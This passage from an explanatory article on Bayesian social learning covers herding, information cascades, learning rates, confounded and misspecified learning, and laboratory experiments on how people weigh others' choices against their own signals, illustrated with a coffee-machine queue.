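With p = 0.7, this gives the earlier bound of 0.917ⁿ, or e^(−0.087n). Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014), in *Rational Groupthink*, prove the classical result that the probability of error falls at exactly this exponential rate. The rate per signal is therefore −ln(2√(p(1 − p))), which is 0.087 for p = 0.7, so about 26 more signals make an error ten times rarer.

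The rate is much lower than 0.339, the average step in the log-odds, because it depends on the rare samples in which bad trials match or outnumber good ones.

### When everyone sees only choices

When each agent receives one signal with p = 0.7 and sees all earlier choices, the error probability never falls below 15.5 percent. If private beliefs are unbounded, agents do reach the truth, and the question becomes how quickly. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues prove that the social log-odds in this case always grow slower than linearly in the number of choices, although the growth can be arbitrarily close to linear for some signal distributions.

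Learning slows because expected choices carry little information. When the social log-odds are x, another purchase adds to them approximately the probability that a shopper in state L would refuse. She would refuse only if her private evidence against the machine outweighed x, and such strong evidence becomes rarer as x grows.

For normally distributed signals with the same variance in both states, the social log-odds grow in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of choices. If each signal favours the right state 70 percent of the time, the social log-odds are only about 6 after a million choices, which is about as much evidence as seven good trials of the coffee machine give. If agents could see the signals themselves, a million of them would bring the log-odds to about 550,000.

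### Counting the mistakes

Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, call learning *efficient* if the expected number of agents who choose wrongly is finite. When beliefs are unbounded and agents see all earlier choices, the number of mistakes is finite in any one queue, but its average over all possible queues can be infinite.

Let F(q) be the probability, before anyone knows the state, that an agent's private belief in H is below q. For signals that treat the two states symmetrically, learning is efficient exactly when the integral of 1/F(q) from 0 to 1 is finite. If F(q) shrinks like q^α as q approaches zero, learning is efficient exactly when α is below 1. A small α gives the distribution a thick tail, so very strong private evidence is fairly common.

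To see where the threshold comes from, suppose the state is L but everyone so far has bought. If the social log-odds are x, the next shopper refuses with probability roughly proportional to e^(−αx), and another purchase raises x by about that probability. After n purchases, the log-odds have therefore grown roughly like (1/α) log n. By Bayes' rule, with an even prior, e^x is the probability of n purchases in a row in state H divided by their probability in state L. The probability in state H levels off at a positive value, so the probability in state L must fall like e^(−x), which is n^(−1/α). The sum of these state-L probabilities over all n is finite only if α is below 1.

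When shoppers have varying numbers of binary trials, the expected number of mistakes can be finite or infinite. If each trial is followed by another with probability 1/2, as in the earlier example of unbounded beliefs, α is 1.17 when p = 0.7, and the expected number is infinite. If the probability of another trial is 0.6, α is 0.92 and the expected number is finite. The average shopper makes only 2.5 trials instead of 2, but the long runs of good or bad trials that end wrong herds become common enough to keep the expected number of mistakes finite.

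Normally distributed signals with equal variances have thinner tails than any power of q, so learning from them is inefficient. Peter Sørensen conjectured in 1996 that the expected time until mistakes stop is always infinite. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues disproved this by showing that the expected time is finite when strong signals are common enough.

Even when the expected total number of mistakes is infinite, there can be few mistakes in any queue of realistic length. Suppose private beliefs are uniform, which gives α = 1, and each agent sees only the latest choice. By Lobel's formula for this case, if one agent is wrong with probability x, the next is wrong with probability x − x². The expected number of mistakes then grows only like the logarithm of the number of agents, reaching about 5 among the first thousand and 12 among the first million.

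Rosenberg and Vieille prove that whether learning is efficient does not depend on whether agents see the whole history or only the latest choice, but this does change how the mistakes are spread. In their *Supplement to "On the Efficiency of Social Learning"* (2019), they calculate that with uniform private beliefs and all choices visible, the first n agents are all wrong with probability about 1/(πn). The expected wait for the first correct choice is therefore infinite. It is finite when agents see only the latest choice, because a long wrong run is then no more convincing than a single wrong choice. The expected number of mistakes is still infinite, because the n-th agent breaks a correct run with probability only about 1/n², but the wrong run that follows lasts for about n agents on average.

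### Watching the latest person or a random one

Whom agents watch can matter much more than how many people they see. Lobel, Acemoglu and colleagues, in *Lower Bounds on the Rate of Learning in Social Networks*, compare queues in which each agent sees one earlier choice, either the latest or one picked at random. If strong signals are common enough, the error probability falls at least as fast as a power of n in the first case and a power of log n in the second. In their example with uniform private beliefs, it falls like 1/n and 1/log n. Their formulas give these error probabilities:

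| Position in the queue | Sees the latest choice | Sees a random earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 8.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 5.3% |

Lobel and colleagues explain that new information enters slowly under random sampling because agents keep observing the same people. When everyone observes the person just before them, the millionth agent's choice draws on a chain of observations through all 999,999 predecessors. When everyone observes a random predecessor, the chain contains only about 14 people on average.

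### Paying people to disagree

To speed up learning, a public body might hide some choices or reward people for relying on their own evidence. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) studies a planner who can do both. The planner sees every choice but not the private signals, and decides what to tell each agent about the past. The planner can also offer each agent a subsidy for choosing one of the two options. A correct choice is worth 1 to the agent, and every subsidy is below 1.

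Hiding some earlier choices can reduce mistakes. Brandl and colleagues give an example in which very rare signals reveal the state and every other signal is right with probability 2/3. If everyone sees all earlier choices, they follow the first person until a revealing signal arrives, and that first choice is wrong about a third of the time. If the second person cannot see the first one's choice, the third person has two independent choices to learn from, and the probability of a wrong herd falls to about 7/27.

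No disclosure policy can make learning efficient if α is at least 1. An agent who receives precise information about the past makes few mistakes, but she relies on it so heavily that her choice reveals little. With vague information, her choice reveals more, but she is wrong more often.

Subsidies do not remove the problem if the expected total of all the subsidies the planner offers is finite. Suppose the social belief in H is 0.999 and private beliefs are uniform. Without a subsidy, an agent refuses only if her private belief is below 0.001. A subsidy of 0.8 for refusing raises this threshold to about 0.009 and, in state L, raises the probability that she breaks the wrong herd from 0.2 to 1.8 percent. But if she buys despite the subsidy, her purchase is stronger evidence for H than it would be without one, and the next agent needs a larger subsidy to be equally willing to refuse.

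A subsidy of 0.8 can raise the cutoff at most ninefold, however extreme the social belief becomes, so it doesn't change the exponent in n^(−1/α). Brandl and colleagues prove that if α is at least 1, learning can be efficient only if the planner keeps making offers that come arbitrarily close to 1, which makes the expected total of his offers infinite.

The planner's average payment can be tiny. In the example, the agent refuses with a probability of only about one in 10,000, since the machine is almost certainly better. The offer of 0.8 therefore costs the planner about 0.00008 on average. Brandl and colleagues prove that even if all choices are visible, the planner can make learning efficient with expected total payments below any positive amount, by subsidising dissent only when the social belief is extreme. This is hard to do in practice because agents must believe that the planner could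 honour an unlimited series of large offers.

These results cover tails that shrink like a power of q. Brandl and colleagues conjecture that the impossibility also holds for thinner tails, such as those of normally distributed signals.

### Underrating other people's evidence

Agents also dissent more if they underestimate one another's evidence. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, study a queue in which agents read their own signals correctly but share a mistaken belief about how often others receive strong signals. The true exponent is α, but agents believe it is β. If β is larger than α, they underestimate one another.

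In an unbroken run of purchases, the n-th agent refuses only if her private belief in H is below a cutoff that falls roughly like n^(−1/β). The probability of this is of order n^(−α/β) if the run is wrong and n^(−(α+1)/β) if it is right. A run is certain to end if its probabilities sum to infinity over n, and otherwise it may last forever. The table uses α = 1.

| Exponent β that agents attribute to others | Refusals in a wrong run | Refusals in a correct run | Long-run result |
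|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | n^(−2) | n^(−4) | A wrong herd can last forever |
| 1 (correct) | n^(−1) | n^(−2) | Learning, with infinitely many expected mistakes |
| 1.5 | n^(−2/3) | n^(−4/3) | Learning, with finitely many expected mistakes |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1) | No herd lasts |

Arieli and colleagues prove that, when β differs from α, learning is efficient if β exceeds α by less than 1 and otherwise fails altogether. An agent who underrates others uses what she sees less well than a correct Bayesian would in her place, but later agents learn more from her choice. In the efficient case, the theorem shows only that the expected number of mistakes is finite, not how large it is or how much underrating would minimise it.

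### A new signal every period

So far each agent has acted only once. Suppose instead that a fixed group of people each try the machine once a week, choose between it and the old one, and see what the others chose the week before. Each person would eventually learn the truth even alone, with an error probability that falls exponentially at a rate of 0.087 a week. If n people shared their trials, the rate would be n times as high. If they see each other's choices but not each other's trials, the rate cannot exceed a fixed limit, however many people there are.

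Harel and colleagues prove this for people who all see one another and care only about making the best choice each week. For binary signals, their limit is the average step in the log-odds:

(2p − 1) × ln(p/(1 − p))

With p = 0.7 this limit is 0.339, or 3.9 times the rate for one person alone. A thousand people who watch one another will therefore eventually make more mistakes than four people who share their trials. For normally distributed signals, the limit is four times the rate for one person alone.

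Harel and colleagues call the cause *rational groupthink*. If everyone starts with the wrong choice, their agreement becomes strong evidence for it and can outweigh each person's own trials for a long time. If the agreement lasts long enough, every member's private evidence will almost certainly favour the right option, yet everyone still chooses the wrong one. In the queue, by contrast, people who join a wrong herd have only one signal each, and many of those signals are misleading.

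Groupthink can begin in the second period. Harel and colleagues also study a case where the group grows while each person's signal weakens, keeping the group's total information per period constant. For any given number of periods, everyone in a large enough group will almost certainly follow the first period's majority throughout. In their numerical example, that majority is right with probability 0.79. If the members shared their signals, they would be right with probability 0.84 in the first period and 0.98 by the fourth.

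Huang and colleagues extend the result to people who plan ahead and see only their neighbours, as long as a chain of observation links everyone to everyone else. The limit holds even though such people might deliberately make a worse choice now to draw out information from others. In equilibrium, everyone on such a network learns at the same rate, since anybody could copy a neighbour. If that rate were too high, choices would become such precise evidence that people would ignore their own signals, and their choices would stop adding information.

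Their limit is twice the log-likelihood ratio of the strongest signal, which is 19 times the rate for a person learning alone when p = 0.7 and 8.6 times when p = 0.9. They also calculate exact error probabilities for people on a long line who each see two neighbours and care only about the current period. In each of the first ten periods after the start, these people are more likely to be wrong than five people who pool their signals.

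In *The Social Learning Barrier*, Brandl lowers the limit for these networks to 0.339 when p = 0.7. He also shows that selfishness doesn't cause the limit, because at least one person would learn no faster than this even if a planner told everyone exactly how to choose.

To see roughly why, suppose everyone has been choosing the old machine, and someone will switch only if her own trials give enough evidence for the new one. If the new machine is better (state H), this evidence grows by about 0.339 a week. If the required amount grew faster, there would be a positive probability that nobody ever switched, and the group would not learn. But if the old machine is better (state L), someone's trials can still meet a requirement of 0.339 a week by chance, and she will switch by mistake. Results with a log-likelihood ratio of x are e^x times less probable in state L than in state H. After t weeks,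 results typical of state H therefore have a probability of about e^(−0.339t) in state L, and mistakes cannot become rarer any faster than this.

Large groups can get arbitrarily close to this limit if everyone follows a suitable rule. When everyone can see everyone else, the rule is that each person relies on her own trials if they favour one option by nearly 0.339 a week, and otherwise copies last week's most popular choice. Selfish people would not follow this rule, because they would make fewer mistakes by always copying the majority. No one yet knows how close selfish people can get to the limit.

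Some members can learn much faster if others give up learning. Suppose half the group always choose according to their latest trial alone. They are still wrong 30 percent of the time, but the other half can infer every result from their choices and learn at a rate of 0.087 × n/2. The limit also disappears if each state has two equally good options, because people can then report the result of their latest trial by which of the two they choose, without any loss.

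## What if agents do not know how the evidence was produced?

Most of the agents discussed so far know how often a trial succeeds in each state, so they can work out how much each result should count. When they don't know this, even unlimited evidence may leave them uncertain, because either state could have produced it.

### Two explanations for the same data

Suppose a trained barista may be running the coffee machine in the shop. Without a barista, trials go well 70 percent of the time if the machine is better and 40 percent of the time if it is worse. With a barista, the figures are 90 and 70 percent. After many thousands of trials, 70 percent have gone well. Either the machine is better and there is no barista, or it is worse and there is one. If the prior is even and shoppers give the barista a probability of 0.1, the odds of a better machine are 0.9/0.1, so shoppers believe with probability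 0.9 that it is better. Further trials will not change this belief, because trials go well 70 percent of the time in both cases.

Economists say that evidence *identifies* the state if the two states can never predict the same long-run data, whatever the other unknowns turn out to be. Here the evidence does not identify the state. Shoppers can still calculate a log-likelihood ratio, but only for all the results together. For each state, they average the probability of those results over the two cases, barista and no barista, and then take the log of the ratio of the two averages. They can't add up a separate log-likelihood ratio for each trial, because whether there was a barista is unknown and affects every trial, just as the shared display unit did in the earlier trials.

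### Messages that change on the way

Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, study binary signals that pass from person to person, as in the children's game of telephone. A learner hears one message from each of many independent chains. She knows how long the chains are and applies Bayes' rule correctly. At each step, a 0 turns into a 1 with probability u, and a 1 turns into a 0 with probability d. The first person's own reading of the state counts as the first step. Write M for 1 − u − d. After T steps,

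share of 1s in state H = (u + d × M^T) / (u + d)

share of 1s in state L = (u − u × M^T) / (u + d)

The two shares differ by M^T, which shrinks exponentially as the chains get longer. If both error rates are 0.1, then M = 0.8. After ten steps, 55.4 percent of messages are 1s in state H and 44.6 percent in state L.

If the learner knows the error rates, each message has a log-likelihood ratio of 0.216 or −0.216, about a quarter of the weight of one trial with p = 0.7. Jackson and colleagues prove that she needs on the order of 1/M^(2T) chains, which is 87 in this example. The majority of 87 messages is right with probability about 0.84, and the majority of 871 with probability above 0.999. Each further step in the chain multiplies the required number by 1.56. If each person also fails to pass the message on 10 percent of the time, she needs about 249 chains.

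If she does not know the error rates, a share of 55.4 percent could also arise in state L, with people turning 0s into 1s with probability 0.124 and 1s into 0s with probability 0.076. With more chains she could measure the share more precisely, but she still could not tell which explanation is right.

She does not need to know everything about the errors. In state H the share of 1s is always above u/(u + d), and in state L it is always below, so knowing this ratio exactly would be enough. But Jackson and colleagues prove that if she is even slightly unsure of the ratio, her belief returns to the prior as the chains get longer, however many chains there are. (The theorem assumes that she considers a continuous range of ratios possible.)

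How long the chains must be depends on how unsure she is. Suppose she knows that the two error rates add up to 0.2 and considers every value of u between 0.09 and 0.11 equally likely. After hearing infinitely many messages, she either learns the state with certainty or keeps exactly her prior.

| Steps in each chain | Probability that she stays at her prior |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0% |
| 11 | 6% |
| 15 | 64% |
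| 20 | 88% |
| 30 | 99% |

People at different distances from the original sources can therefore disagree permanently, even if they share a prior and reason correctly. A health scientist who talks to researchers may learn whether a food is harmful, while someone who hears about it through a chain of twenty people learns almost nothing. That person would learn more if she knew how many people had relayed each message, because comparing shorter chains with longer ones would help her estimate the error rates.

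The number of messages can also be evidence if people are more likely to pass on a 1 than a 0. In a field where researchers mostly share significant results, hearing nothing suggests that the results were insignificant. But counting messages does not solve the problem, because a small change in the ratio of the error rates eventually has a larger effect than the state on how many messages survive.

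### Lasting disagreement about public evidence

Two people who see the same signals can also fail to agree. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study two people who see an endless series of public signals and are slightly unsure how reliable the signals are.

Suppose Nadia initially gives H a probability of 1/3 and Tom gives it 2/3. Nadia is 99 percent sure that the probability that a trial matches the state is within 0.005 of 0.70. Tom is 99 percent sure that it is within 0.005 of 0.72. Each spreads the remaining 1 percent evenly over all values from 0 to 1, separately for each state.

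If 70 percent of trials go well in the long run, Nadia regards this as 9,901 times as probable in state H as in state L, and her belief in H rises to 0.9998. Tom had thought that share very unlikely, and equally so in both states, so he concludes that the trials are uninformative and returns to his prior of 2/3. If 72 percent go well, Tom becomes almost certain of H and Nadia returns to her prior of 1/3. At most other shares, both return to their priors. Their beliefs always end up at least about 1/3 apart. Before the trials start, each is 99 percent sure of learning the truth and expects the other not to.

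Acemoglu and colleagues prove that as people become surer how reliable the signals are, each becomes almost certain to learn the state. They also prove that, for any standard model in which people know the signal probabilities, some form of uncertainty about those probabilities leaves people's beliefs far apart, however small it is made.

In the main example, each person has a best guess at the signals' accuracy and considers other values less likely the further they are from it. As this uncertainty shrinks, disagreement disappears if the probability of a large error falls off exponentially or faster, as it does for a normal distribution. If the probability falls off only like a power of the distance, some disagreement remains, though it can be tiny. Suppose both people start at 1/2 and the density falls like the inverse square of the distance. With best guesses of 0.6 and 0.8, they expect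 to end up about 0.2 apart, but with 0.70 and 0.72 the gap is only 0.002.

Disagreement may also take a long time to appear. When uncertainty is small, beliefs first come close together, and they move apart only when there are enough trials to distinguish a share of 70 percent from one of 72 percent.

### A source that may be worthless

Agents may also doubt whether their signals contain any information. Huang (2024), in *Learning about Informativeness*, studies a queue in which everyone's signals come from the same kind of source, which is either informative or pure noise. Everyone sees all earlier choices, and informative signals can be of any strength. An outside observer who saw the signals would eventually learn whether the source was informative. Huang asks whether an observer who sees only the choices can also learn this.

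With an even prior, agents always act as if their signals were informative, because if the source is worthless, both options are equally good and they lose nothing by following it. If the source is informative, all agents therefore make the right choice from some point on. If it is worthless and strong signals are common enough, someone eventually breaks every run of identical choices, and an observer learns from the endless switching that the source is noise. If strong signals are too rare, a run can last forever, and the observer cannot tell it from the consensus that an informative source would produce.

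Suppose signals are normally distributed and the mean of the noise is between the means for H and L. The observer then learns the truth if and only if the noise has a larger variance than the informative signals. Huang simulated 1,000 queues with worthless sources, setting the variance of informative signals at 2. With a noise variance of 3, the observer's average belief that the source was informative fell to about 0.3 after 60 choices. With a noise variance of 1, it levelled off near 0.48 after about 20 choices.

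The same reasoning applies to shoppers who, after each trial, run another with probability 1/2. If the shop's machine is no better than a coin toss, then after n purchases in a row the next shopper refuses to buy with probability of order n^(−1.33). These probabilities have a finite sum, so the run of purchases can last forever, and the observer cannot be sure of detecting the worthless machine.

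People can therefore all make the right choice without ever becoming certain that it is right. Huang proves that when the source is informative, the social belief converges to certainty only if the observer also learns that the source is informative. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, Huang lets the noise take only values very close to zero. Almost every agent can then tell from her own signal that the source is informative, but an observer who sees only the agents' choices cannot.

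If the prior is not exactly even, the observer cannot be sure of learning the truth about the source. An agent who is sufficiently convinced that the source is worthless chooses the option the prior favours whatever her signal, so her choice reveals nothing about it. But when the prior is close to even and strong noise signals are common, the observer comes close to the truth with high probability.

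### Seeing how choices turned out

People often see results without knowing the choices behind them. A farmer may see her neighbour's harvest but not how he planted. Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026), in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, study a model in which people choose one after another. Each person has a private signal and sees the outcomes of all earlier choices, but not the choices themselves.

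Suppose that a household is happy with its coffee with probability 3/4 if it chose the right machine and 1/4 if it did not. Each shopper has one trial with p = 0.7. While the social belief is between 0.3 and 0.7, everybody follows her own trial and chooses correctly with probability 0.7. The share of happy households is then

0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60

whichever machine is better, so nobody learns anything from other households.

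Suppose instead that the prior is 0.8. The first shopper buys the new machine whatever her trial showed, so everyone can tell what she chose, and whether she is happy with it is informative. If she is happy, the social log-odds rise by 1.099. If she is not, they fall by 1.099, from 1.386 to 0.288, a belief of 0.57, and learning stops. The log-odds eventually reach this point with probability 1/3 in state H and with certainty in state L. On average, late shoppers are right with probability 0.86.

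Agents do better if their own trials are less reliable. With p = 0.55, a trial shifts the log-odds by only 0.201, so at social log-odds of 0.288 everyone still buys regardless of her trial. Choices remain predictable and every outcome is informative, so the agents learn the truth.

Danenberg and Wolitzky call this *match confounding*, because the outcome depends on whether the choice matches the state. With the continuous signals they use, there is always one social belief at which outcomes are uninformative. Whether the queue can get stuck there depends on the private signals. In an example with the same probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, it can get stuck if private beliefs range more widely than about 0.3 to 0.7. At that threshold, the worst-case long-run probability of a correct choice drops from 1 to about 0.60. If private beliefs can take any value from 0 to 1, that probability is 0.75. Unbounded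 private beliefs therefore do not guarantee learning here, although they do when people see all earlier choices.

In *oppositional confounding*, the choice and the state push the outcome in opposite directions, and the choice has the larger effect. Suppose that an unvaccinated child falls ill with probability 0.9 if a disease is highly infectious and 0.8 if it is not. For a vaccinated child, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. If all parents make the same choice, a higher illness rate indicates that the disease is highly infectious. But parents with good private information vaccinate more when the disease is highly infectious. If 4/7 of them vaccinate in that case and 3/7 otherwise, half of all children fall ill in both cases.

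When private signals are weak, the vaccination rates in the two states are too similar for this to happen, and parents learn the truth. In Danenberg and Wolitzky's example, parents can fail to learn it once private beliefs range more widely than about 0.36 to 0.64.

In the earlier queue example, isolated shoppers helped others learn the truth by following their own signals, but only because others could see their choices. Hidden choices are harder to guess when they depend on private signals. The result depends on the setting, however. In a 2018 model by Wolitzky, a very large crowd acts in each period and people sample past outcomes at random. Better private signals there help people overcome a problem much like oppositional confounding. If an outcome can take more than two values, such as several levels of satisfaction, confounding requires an unlikely coincidence among the probabilities.

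Smith and Sørensen introduced *confounded learning* in their 2000 paper for agents who see others' choices but not their tastes. For example, let H mean that a machine makes strong coffee and L that it makes mild coffee. Half of the shoppers want strong coffee and half want mild. At even odds with p = 0.7, 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other buy, so half of all shoppers buy in either state. No one can therefore learn the state from these choices, even though every shopper uses her own signal. In Smith and Sørensen's model, confounding arises only at particular beliefs, whereas Jackson and colleagues' long chains cause it for essentially any prior.

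### Agents who are sure of a wrong model

All these agents consider the true explanation possible, but others are certain of a false one. For example, people may count the same evidence twice because they think each report is independent. According to the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, even small errors of this kind grow into large and lasting mistakes in some models but not in others.

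In Bohren's (2016) model, some people in a queue choose only by their own signals, and everybody else may overestimate or underestimate how many do so. Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, give a general test for what happens in such cases. It applies to shoppers with p = 0.7, 20 percent of whom follow only their own trials.

Once the others are almost certain that the machine is better, only these independent shoppers refuse. They make up 20 percent of the queue, so 6 percent of all shoppers refuse in state H and 14 percent in state L. The others compare the refusals they see with the rates they expect in each state. On average, their log-odds move towards the state whose expected rate is closer to the actual rate in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

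| Believed share of independent shoppers | Refusals expected in H | Refusals expected in L | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 7% | Beliefs never settle |
| 20% (correct) | 6% | 14% | Certainty of the truth |
| 25% | 7.5% | 17.5% | Certainty of the truth |
| 35% | 10.5% | 24.5% | Certainty of the truth or of the wrong state |

In the last row, when agents wrongly believe the state is H, 14 percent refuse. This is closer to the 10.5 percent they expect in state H than to the 24.5 percent they expect in state L, so observing refusals strengthens their mistaken belief. In the first row, observing refusals weakens even a correct belief in H, because the actual refusal rate of 6 percent is closer to what agents expect in state L.

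Between about 13 and 29 percent, agents still learn the truth despite the error. Bohren and Hauser prove more generally that this happens if agents' errors are small enough. Their theorem assumes two states and requires that, whatever agents currently believe, one choice is more common in state H and another in state L. The independent shoppers ensure this because their choices always depend on the state.

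*Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) finds that an arbitrarily small error about the distribution of other people's tastes can prevent learning. In the model, the state can take any value in an interval, and people in a very large population each receive one private signal at the start. They then meet at random and see one another's choices, which depend on both taste and belief. Everyone would learn the state if they had correct beliefs about the distribution of tastes.

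Suppose a machine's quality is a number between −1 and 1 and people buy if quality plus taste is above zero. Tastes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but everyone thinks the standard deviation is 0.99. If people believe the quality is 0.5, they expect 30.7 percent of others to refuse, but 30.9 percent do. They conclude the quality must be a little lower. The mismatch disappears only when they believe the quality is 0, because half then refuse under either distribution. Everyone therefore becomes certain that the quality is 0, even if it is 0.9.

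The true quality stops mattering because people's choices eventually depend on it only through their beliefs. If someone kept receiving signals generated directly by the true quality and slightly misread them, she would end up only slightly wrong, because new signals would keep correcting her.

The number of possible states also matters. Frick and colleagues show that if quality can take only finitely many values, people still learn the truth when their error is below some threshold, because a small mismatch does not make them switch to another value. The threshold shrinks to zero as the values become more closely spaced. Frick and colleagues therefore suggest that a central bank or consumer agency may sometimes do better to release vague information than precise figures.

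But having only two states does not guarantee robustness. In the two-state queue that Arieli and colleagues study, nobody ignores earlier choices, and a wrong herd can last forever if people overrate others' evidence even slightly.

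## Do people combine evidence as the theory says?

Whether a group learns can depend on small errors in how its members read one another, so it matters which errors people actually make. Experimenters can measure this in a laboratory because they know every signal. Suppose a person with an even prior forms

log-odds = a × log-likelihood ratio of her own signal + b × log-likelihood ratio of what she has observed

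Bayes' rule requires a and b both to be 1. If b is below 1, she trusts other people's evidence too little. If she counts a signal more than once because it reached her by several routes, she gives it a weight above 1.

### Guessing the urn

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the queue into a guessing game. Urn A held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and urn B held two marked "b" and one marked "a". The experimenters picked an urn at random. Six students in turn each saw one ball in private and announced a guess about which urn it came from, earning $2 if they were right.

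Each ball drawn matches the urn with probability 2/3. If the first two guesses are the same, they should start a cascade, as in the coffee-machine queue. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible.

Identical guesses alone are weak evidence of a cascade, because most of the students' balls may match. Cases where a person's own ball contradicts the earlier guesses are more informative. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments to see how people behave in these cases. The data covered 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, according to a passage quoted in the Overcoming Bias blog post *The Wisdom Of Others*.

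Most participants chose wrongly when the best choice was to follow others against their own signal. On average, people went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, whereas a person with correct expectations would do so at any odds above even. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker reports that people in these situations earned 53 percent of the possible payoff, barely more than by guessing at random.

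### How large is the bias?

Weizsäcker used the outcomes of the experiments to work out when participants did better by following others. For each situation, such as two guesses of A followed by a ball marked B, he counted how often the urn was A. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, object that these counts partly reflect chance, which participants could not have foreseen. The experimenters had told participants the exact prior and signal accuracy, but in a small experiment urn A might come up in 60 percent of rounds by chance. A participant who relied on the stated prior would then seem to have made a mistake.

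Ziegelmeyer and colleagues calculated what Weizsäcker's method would show for imaginary players who interpret others correctly and make only occasional random errors. In one case, these players followed others 88 percent of the time when that was the best choice, but the method gave a figure of 61 percent.

They then repeated the analysis on a data set that overlaps with Weizsäcker's by about 95 percent. They used the true prior and signal accuracy, and estimated only how people choose. By this measure, when the best choice meant going against their own signal, people made it 60 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in Weizsäcker's analysis. When their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92 percent of the time. Half abandoned their own signal once the other option was right with probability 0.61, compared with 0.68 in Weizsäcker's.

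Ziegelmeyer and colleagues call people moderately successful at learning from others. When following others was the more profitable choice, participants earned 87 percent of what the best choices would have earned. This result and Weizsäcker's 53 percent are closer than they look, because they are shares of different amounts. His figure must be a share of the full prize, since random guessing wins half the prizes, and even the best choices often fail to win the prize.

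Both analyses reject the hypothesis that participants' expectations are correct. Chance affects the results less in situations that occurred often, but the bias persists there. In Weizsäcker's web appendix, a fitted straight line reaches one half at a probability of about 0.75 for situations with more than ten observations, and at about 0.66 for those with more than 100. However, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues cite one of their own experiments, with almost 20,000 observations, in which the bias nearly disappeared. Participants in that experiment met many more situations, so practice may reduce the bias.

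Either estimate can be converted into weights. Suppose a person's own signal is right with probability 0.7, so its log-likelihood ratio is 0.847, and the choices she has seen point the other way. For the combined odds to be 2 to 1 against her signal, those choices must have a log-likelihood ratio of 0.847 + log 2 = 1.540. If she is indifferent at that point, the weight a on her signal and the weight b on the choices satisfy a × 0.847 = b × 1.540, so b is 0.55 times a.

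| Source of the estimate | Odds against her own signal when she switches | b if a is 1 | a if b is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ziegelmeyer and colleagues | 1.56 to 1 | 0.65 | 1.53 |
| Weizsäcker | 2 to 1 | 0.55 | 1.82 |

Yes-or-no choices reveal only the ratio of the weight people give their own evidence to the weight they give everyone else's. The choices therefore can't show whether people overweight their own evidence or underweight other people's, because they would switch at the same point in either case.

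### Measuring the two weights separately

In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2021) separated the weights by asking participants for their beliefs. In the working paper, 119 participants, mostly undergraduates at University College London, took turns in groups of about ten or of four. Each stated the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that a good was worth 100 units rather than 0. The payment rule rewarded honest answers.

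Everyone after the first person answered twice, once after seeing the earlier statements and again after seeing a signal of their own. Signals were right with probability 0.7, or between 0.70 and 0.71 in some sessions. The first answer depends only on b, and the change between the two answers gives a.

Different theories predict different weights on the earlier signals. The table shows the predictions for the fifth person's first answer.

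| Theory | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 | Signal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| People think everyone ahead used only a private signal | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| People know how often each statement goes with each value, but ignore the order of statements | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| People think others misread their signals | k | k | k | k |

The data fit the last row, where k is a number below 1. The estimated common weight for the fifth person is 0.50, and Angrisani and colleagues could not reject equal weights at the 5 percent level for any position in the queue. Across all positions, the estimate of k is 0.49, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.71. The second answers give an estimate of 0.57. The weight on a person's own signal is close to 1 at almost every position, so the error is in b.

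Suppose three people have had good signals and the fourth has a bad one. By Bayes' rule, the fourth person should believe the state is good with probability 0.845. Someone who counted the first signal four times, the second twice and the third once would reach 0.994. Someone who gave each earlier signal only 0.49 times the weight of their own (k = 0.49) would reach 0.60.

A control group of 30 people saw a series of signals directly and generally weighted each one correctly. People can therefore do the arithmetic of combining several signals, but they make mistakes when the signals come through other people.

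Some mistrust of other participants is reasonable, because they make mistakes. After seeing their own signals, people moved their stated beliefs in the wrong direction 6 percent of the time. If that were the only error, the correct weight on other people's signals would be about 0.87. A weight of 0.49 would be correct only if others misread about 24 percent of their signals.

This cost the participants little money. The first person in the queue earned 96 percent of what a Bayesian would have earned on average, and the last few earned about 90 percent. If everyone keeps giving earlier signals the same positive weight, beliefs still converge to the truth in a long queue.

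In a queue where people see only choices, such mistrust can even help those who come later. Suppose everyone in the coffee-machine queue uses k = 0.49 and knows that the others do too. Two purchases then count for 0.49 × 1.695 = 0.830, just too little to outweigh one bad trial. A cascade therefore needs a lead of three purchases instead of two, and the probability of a wrong cascade falls from 15.5 to 7.3 percent. The third shopper does worse, however, and is right with probability 0.70 instead of 0.784. A slightly higher k also removes the benefit, since with k = 0.57 two purchases are enough to start a cascade, as they are for Bayesians.

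Weizsäcker's web appendix shows a similar delay. When everyone so far has made the same choice, people early in the queue mostly follow their own signals, but those further back learn from the others fairly quickly.

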